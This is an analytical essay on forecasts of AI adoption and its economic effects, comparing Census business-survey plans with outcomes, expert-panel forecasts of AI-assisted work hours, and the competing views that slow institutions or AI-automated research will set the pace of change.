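Demand for computing follows the number of tokens more closely than the number of users, but cheaper models usually need less computing per token. AI companies also use large amounts of computing to train models before anyone uses them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast that AI will account for 7% of American electricity use by 2030. We can't tell from adoption rates whether that is too high, since a country could reach 7% with many light users or with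 a few companies running agents all day.

A rough calculation based on hours of use is more informative about productivity than the adoption rate. Bick and colleagues estimated that American workers spent 5.2% of their hours using generative AI in early 2026. If workers got 25% more done in each of those hours, total output would rise by about 1.3%. Doubling the number of users would add very little if the new users used a chatbot for only five minutes a week.

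Job forecasts need still more information, because a firm can count as an adopter for years before it changes how many people it employs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that generative AI's effects on productivity and employment in the wider economy were modest compared with those in experiments, probably because firms needed to reorganise work and invest in other things first. In the Census Bureau's AI supplement, 66% of firms used AI only to assist with tasks, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

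### Do firms do what they plan?

The Census survey also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which makes it one of the few sources of adoption forecasts that anyone can check against later adoption.

| Forecast | Expected rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, for mid-2025 (old question) | about 9% | about 9% |
| End of 2025, for the first half of 2026 | over 20% | 19.8% in early May |
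| April 2026, for autumn 2026 | about 22% | 24.6% in early October |

Allen found that adoption at the end of June 2025 was in line with firms' plans. By early May 2026, adoption was already close to the next forecast, with almost two months left. The survey's later results imply a rate of about 22% by August, so adoption probably passed 20% around the middle of the year.

In spring 2026, firms underestimated how much their use of AI would grow by autumn. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the rate of AI use at about 18% in April and reports that firms expected it to rise four points by autumn, but it reached 24.6% even before the survey question's wording changed in October. In Census Bureau surveys from December to early May, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months. Even the top of that range was two points below the 25.0% rate in late October.

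These plans were good forecasts, but perhaps no better than a straight-line extrapolation. The rate under the new wording was 17.3% in November 2025 and 19.8% in early May. A straight line through those two points gives about 22% for early October, the same as the firms' forecast. Neither predicted the faster growth after May.

The totals also don't show whether individual firms did what they expected to do. Suppose 22 of 100 firms expect to be using AI in six months. If 24 then use it, the forecast was two firms too low, but perhaps five of those 22 didn't use it and seven others did. The bureau surveys the same firms again during the year, so it could check how often a firm's own forecast was wrong.

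Executives' longer-term expectations look very different. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, on net, only 4% of firms expect to move from using no AI to using some within three years. Firms in most of the seven countries expect their use of generative AI to decrease. In the Census survey, adoption rose by more than four percentage points in the five months after May. The surveys cover different firms, and executives already report such high adoption that there is little room for growth. The expected decrease in generative AI use is harder to explain, and nobody can check whether the forecast was right until 2029.

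### Forecasts by experts

Most forecasting surveys ask what AI will be able to do rather than how many people will use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts from a large tournament. Both specialists and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had underestimated progress on three tests of language models. Specialists had given the actual results probabilities of 21% to 44%, and superforecasters 7% to 20%. Their forecasts on these tests don't show whether they would also underestimate adoption.

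The best adoption forecasts come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has 339 members from industry, universities and policy organisations. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the panel's median forecast that generative AI will assist 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030.

The panel's forecast for 2025 can now be checked, and it was probably slightly low. The closest measurement is Bick and colleagues' 5.2% for January and February 2026, just after the year ended. The share was already about 4.1% in November 2024, so the panel in effect predicted no growth in 2025. If the two measurements are comparable, the share grew by roughly 22% a year between them. At that rate, it would reach only 12% or 13% by mid-2030. To reach 18% by then, it would have to grow by about 32% a year from early 2026.

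There is also a lot of uncertainty around the median. A small play-money prediction market on the same question for 2030 gave a 15% chance to shares below 10%, and a 20% chance to "Other", which presumably means shares above 50%. The experts may also have changed their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panel members raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 over the nine months to spring 2026.

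Some researchers have suggested, less formally, that adoption was near a limit, and these predictions have fared badly. Liu and Wang read ChatGPT's 2023 plateau this way, and Misra and colleagues suggested a potential ceiling of around 25–40% for richer countries under current conditions. By the second quarter of 2026, adoption had reached 49.6% in France and 40.6% in South Korea. Forecasts have also erred by overestimating how quickly AI would spread. Anthropic, for example, predicted when Claude use would even out across American states, then soon pushed the date back by several years.

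### Slow institutions or fast research?

On November 10, 2026, two groups published very different views of the next few years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will set the pace of social change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to study how to shorten such delays. Two of them had set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which also treats electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

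The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to automate AI research first. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

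Lifland and colleagues' main evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, they calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In their August model, even the most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

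Adoption data to date fit the slower view well. Workers use AI for a small share of their hours, and 57% of AI-using firms in the Census supplement use it in only one to three business functions. But the faster view doesn't require 2026 to look any different, because the large changes it predicts come after AI has automated research. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two views are equally likely, and that this year's adoption figures had a 60% chance of occurring under the slower view and a 50% chance under the faster one. The figures would raise the probability of the slower view only from 50% to about 55% (0.30 / 0.55).

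Research automation could also happen without changing any adoption rate. An AI company with 5,000 employees employs about 0.0001% of the world's working-age people. A survey of firms would count it as one adopter both before and after its AI took over the research. Its most capable models may run only on its own computers, where no outside company records the traffic.

Spending is the main link between adoption data and the faster forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when AI could replace a leading company's human programmers in three ways: from revenue, from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. Revenue also helps pay for the computing that research needs, so a long slump in AI spending would be some evidence against very fast progress. But a slow month like October is weak evidence,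 because falling prices can hold back revenue while models improve and people use them more.

Research itself would provide more direct evidence than adoption surveys, which can't settle whether AI will soon fully automate research, however large their samples. Here the two groups emphasise different results. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. That result is consistent with METR's estimate, since AI could speed up researchers who choose the questions and check the results even if it can't write a good paper alone. But it makes a quick move from a speed-up of 1.7 times to full automation less certain.

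If AI did automate research in 2027, past adoption could be a poor guide to future adoption, so new adoption data would become more useful. Modis argues that an S-curve forecast holds only while the kinds of events that shaped the past data continue. Rival companies have often launched better models since 2022, so more launches shouldn't break the trend, but AI that could run whole projects in place of staff might.

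The Census survey offers a simple baseline for spotting such a break. If the odds that an American firm uses AI keep rising at their 2026 pace, about 37% of firms will use it by the end of 2027. If the rate is much higher and the share of work hours involving AI has also risen sharply, that would count against the view that institutions set the pace of adoption. If the rate is near 37% despite far more capable AI, that would support this view, but it wouldn't refute the forecast about research, because firms could be slow to use what AI companies had already built.
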